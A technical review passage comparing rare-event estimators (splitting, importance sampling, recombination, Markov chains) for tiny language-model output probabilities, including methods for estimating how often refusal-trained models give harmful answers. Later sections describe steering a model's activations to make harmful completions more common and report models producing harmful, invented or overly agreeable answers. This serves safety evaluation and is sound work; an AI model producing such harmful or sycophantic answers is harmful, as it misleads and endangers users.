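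The particles should follow the distribution of the network's activations, which has no known formula. Parulekar and Liu approximate it by rescaling 65,536 recorded activation vectors and giving each coordinate an independent Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The method uses 2,000 particles, keeps the highest-scoring 40% at each level, and makes 900 Langevin moves per particle before setting the next level. These moves follow the gradient of the fitted density and use the score only to reject particles that fall below the level.

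The moves seem to work well. The score's autocorrelation time was 9 to 13 moves in the runs Parulekar and Liu show, far below 900. In tuning, Langevin moves beat a random walk with twice as many steps. They did not try the normal-preserving move, which needs no gradient, although independent t variables are easy to transform to normal ones.

When the raw estimates were used without a fitted curve, the importance samplers often found no failing input and returned zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were centred closer to the true values but were more scattered from token to token.

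### How the penalty changes the ranking

To compare methods that return zero, Parulekar and Liu define a family of losses,

L = p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p̂ = 0, and α sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. For α = 1.5 and negligible ε, the loss is 2(√k + 1/√k − 2) for an error of a factor of k in either direction. Wu and Hilton used α = 2, which gives a loss of about 990 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and about 6 for one 1,000 times too high.

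The table shows average losses over the eight input distributions.

| Layers | α | Independent-token importance sampling | Markov chain importance sampling | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
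| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting performs best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with recombination on the two-layer model. The tie is due to hexadecimal strings. Without them, splitting's average on that model would be 19 and recombination's would be 52. When underestimates are penalized more, recombination performs best on all three models because it tends to overestimate.

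Importance sampling comes last throughout, although it previously ranked above recombination. Part of the change comes from Parulekar and Liu's correction of a code error that had made recombination look worse. The treatment of zero estimates probably matters more. At α = 1.5, estimating zero for a token with p = 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 330. A method that was exactly right for 80% of such tokens and returned zero for the rest would have an average loss of 67, while one that was wrong by a factor of 100 for every token would average 16. The earlier fitted curve replaced zeros with a sensible small number, but it relied on known probabilities that no real user would have.

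The new comparison leaves out the constant estimate that Wu and Hilton used as a baseline. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, answering 3 × 10⁻⁷ for every token would give an average loss of about 6 at α = 1.5 and about 4 at α = 2, lower than every average in the corresponding rows of the table. This constant was chosen with the range known in advance, which gives it an advantage. A minority of very bad estimates also dominates the methods' averages, so the table is better evidence of how each method fails than of how accurate it is on a typical token.

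The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens. At p = 10⁻⁹, 2³² inputs produce only about four failures, so the reference's relative error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 failures. Splitting then no longer beat recombination on every model. It did better on the rarer tokens, including those with 50 to 200 failures, whose references are fairly reliable, while recombination did better on the most common tokens in the two- and four-layer models.

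### What the benchmark says about the two families

These results don't show that splitting is better than importance sampling, because the methods also sample from different spaces and distributions. The importance samplers draw texts and reweight them to match the true distribution of texts, so their estimates converge to p with enough calls. The splitting estimate converges to the failure probability under the fitted distribution of activations, which may be far from p. Some of the activations that splitting visits may not correspond to any text.

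Repeated runs separate random error from bias. For p = 10⁻⁷, splitting needs about 18 levels, and the ideal formula gives a relative error of about 12%. In five runs per token, the typical spread was between almost zero and 26%, roughly as the theory predicts. But the errors of the averaged estimates had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and distribution. The close agreement between runs did not reveal that splitting was measuring the wrong distribution.

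The choice of fitted distribution matters most for hexadecimal strings. In a test with 12 target tokens on the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. They found none using a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, one with five, six with ten, and eleven using a normal distribution. They conclude that heavy tails are essential. However, the published algorithm gives every coordinate a scale of one, so its variance is 1.67 with five degrees of freedom, while the rescaled activations have variance 1. If the scale stayed at one throughout the test, the variances were 3, 1.67, 1.25 and 1, and some of the improvement may come from a wider distribution rather than heavier tails. Over 512 coordinates, raising the variance from 1 to 1.67 increases the length of a typical vector from about 23 to about 29.

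A fairer test would run importance sampling on the same fitted activations, where the recombination method already computes a design point. Wu and Hilton note that the region where the model outputs the target is convex, so every failing vector lies in the half-space defined by the region's nearest point. For a normal fit, a single proposal centred at that point would have bounded weights, by the argument about dominating points. It would have the same bias from the fitted distribution but might need far fewer evaluations.

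The opposite experiment, splitting over texts, has not been done either. It seems easier than Parulekar and Liu suggest when they call it difficult because text is discrete. Since the tokens are independent, a move can redraw one token from its original distribution and accept the new text if its score is still above the level. This is Au and Beck's component-wise idea, and it needs neither gradients nor a fitted distribution. With 65,000 calls and γ = 3, the error formula for subset simulation gives an error of about 20% at p = 10⁻⁹. The error on real texts would probably be larger, because changing one token can make the score jump, but even an error several times larger would be small on this benchmark.

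Plain Monte Carlo, a much simpler method, looks better than splitting once computation is taken into account. On the two-layer model, splitting took 408 seconds per target token, compared with 72 and 132 for the importance samplers and 1.3 for recombination. The arithmetic splitting used for one token was equivalent to about 8 million ordinary model calls, which would give plain Monte Carlo an error of about 11% at p = 10⁻⁵ and 35% at 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo also estimates every token's probability from the same inputs. Splitting for 256 tokens took about half as much arithmetic as the whole reference run of 4.3 billion inputs. Splitting should compare better on larger models, because each move evaluates only the last step of the network, however many layers come before it.

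### Harmful completions to a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed and the completion is random, the probability of a completion is known exactly, because the model computes the probability of every token it writes. Few other applications give importance sampling this advantage. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer, as decided by an automatic judge.

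The study used 313 harmful requests and five open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random completions per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The proposal is the same model with its internal activations shifted so that harmful answers become more common, a technique called steering. For a completion of tokens y₁, …, y_L, the importance weight is the product

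w = Πⱼ P(yⱼ | prompt, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) / Q(yⱼ | prompt, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where P is the original model and Q the steered one. Here the number of tokens acts as the dimension. If steering contributed 0.05 per token to the relative entropy, a completion of 200 tokens would have D = 10 and need about 22,000 samples.

Angell and colleagues limit this growth by steering only the first part of a completion and letting the original model write the rest. The later tokens cancel out of the weight, just as the untouched directions did in the subspace methods. Using the steered model for only 20 tokens would reduce D to 1 in this example. They also mix the two models' probabilities at every token. If the shares are equal, each token contributes a factor of at most two, but 20 factors of two still multiply to about a million. Drawing a fixed share of whole completions from the original model would limit the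 weight much more tightly.

The proposal therefore has three settings: the strength of the steering, the point where it stops and the share of the original model. Angell and colleagues choose them with a version of the cross-entropy method. They draw completions under random settings, weight the harmful ones, and pick from a grid the combination that makes those completions most likely. They use a tenth of the requests for this, then apply the chosen proposal to all of them. Because they fit three settings instead of a covariance matrix, they avoid the usual difficulty of fitting a high-dimensional proposal.

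With 1,000 completions per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary completions, and Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. They also tested two kinds of bad answer to harmless questions, invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, using 20 questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

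The reference estimates, which come from 10,000 completions, limit what these tests can confirm. At p = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 completions contain one harmful answer on average and none in 37% of cases, and Angell and colleagues leave out the requests for which the reference is zero. Their example is estimating probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 completions. If those 500 are as informative as 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary completions, the relative error is still 100% to 140%, so the estimate gives only an order of magnitude.

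Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small for the reference to check. An estimate this small can arise when the steered model produces harmful answers that the original model would hardly ever write. The original model may have other harmful answers that are much more probable but absent from the sample, in which case the estimate misses a failure region and is far too low.

The study doesn't include splitting, which would be hard to use with this judge because it gives only five possible scores. Scores of 0.75 or more count as harmful, which leaves at most two intermediate levels between a refusal and a failure. Importance sampling with a steered proposal needs only the final harmful-or-not result, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

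### Markov chains over whole completions

A Markov chain can move from one completion to another when the score is finely graded. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) do this for TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They score each text's reading difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length, and ask how often the model produces text that is very hard to read.

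A move cuts the current 100-token completion at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. This resembles the trajectory splitting used for earthquake loads. Instead of sharp levels, the chain follows a series of tilted distributions,

P(y) exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where P(y) is the model's probability of completion y, φ(y) is its score, and each λ has its own normalising constant Z(λ). Positive λ favours low scores and negative λ favours high ones. The chain passes through ten values in each direction, moving gradually further from ordinary text.

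The samples from all these distributions are then combined by importance weights,

w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ aⱼ exp(−λⱼφ(y))/Z(λⱼ),

where aⱼ is the share of samples drawn with λⱼ. The model's probability P(y) has cancelled, so the number of tokens doesn't enter the weights directly. The constants Z(λⱼ) are unknown, but they satisfy a set of equations that the same samples solve. The method thus uses importance weights to combine the samples and, like splitting, depends on Markov chain moves to reach rare completions.

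Dorman and colleagues compared it with 4.2 million ordinary completions, using about 400 million generated tokens for each method. Ordinary sampling can't measure probabilities much below 2 × 10⁻⁷ with this many samples. The chains reached densities orders of magnitude lower, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates.

However, the chains had not fully converged. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with runs of half the length, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%. They think these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. They also discarded samples from values of λ where parallel chains disagreed, and capped the readability score at 15 because a few extreme texts had caused the chains to reject most moves. There is no independent reference for checking the estimates for the rarest texts.

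When a property such as harmful content is absent from nearly all completions, Dorman and colleagues recommend using a substitute score that varies smoothly. A poor substitute could lead the chain towards the wrong texts, as misleading scores do in splitting. However, the basic method only needs a model that can continue a given text, without access to its activations or token probabilities.

### Learned levels for harmful answers

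*SCARCE* tries to supply such a graded score for subset simulation. It passes each answer through Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and records the internal activations. The score that performed best was the answer's position along the direction in which these activations vary most. Subset simulation then estimates the probability that an answer's score passes a chosen threshold.

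That event, A, is only a substitute for the harmful event H, so the method multiplies the estimate of P(A) by a correction measured on labelled answers. The correction is the share of A that is harmful divided by the share of H that lies in A:

P(H | A) / P(A | H) = P(H)/P(A).

With perfect measurements, the corrected estimate equals P(H) whatever A is. But this requires labelled answers from the distribution of interest, which already show how common harmful answers are. When the type of attack changed, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new correction reduced it to 2.9%.

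Failures in this test are also rare partly because the study assumes that few users attack. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, a rate that plain counting can measure with a few thousand attempts. The reference then multiplies this rate by the assumed fraction of users who attack, as small as 0.001, which gives probabilities around 10⁻⁴. *SCARCE* differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference itself was uncertain by about 28%. The study did not compare *SCARCE* with importance sampling or the cross-entropy method. A stronger test would use harmful answers that are rare even among attacks, and would check the estimate against a large sample that was not used in the correction.
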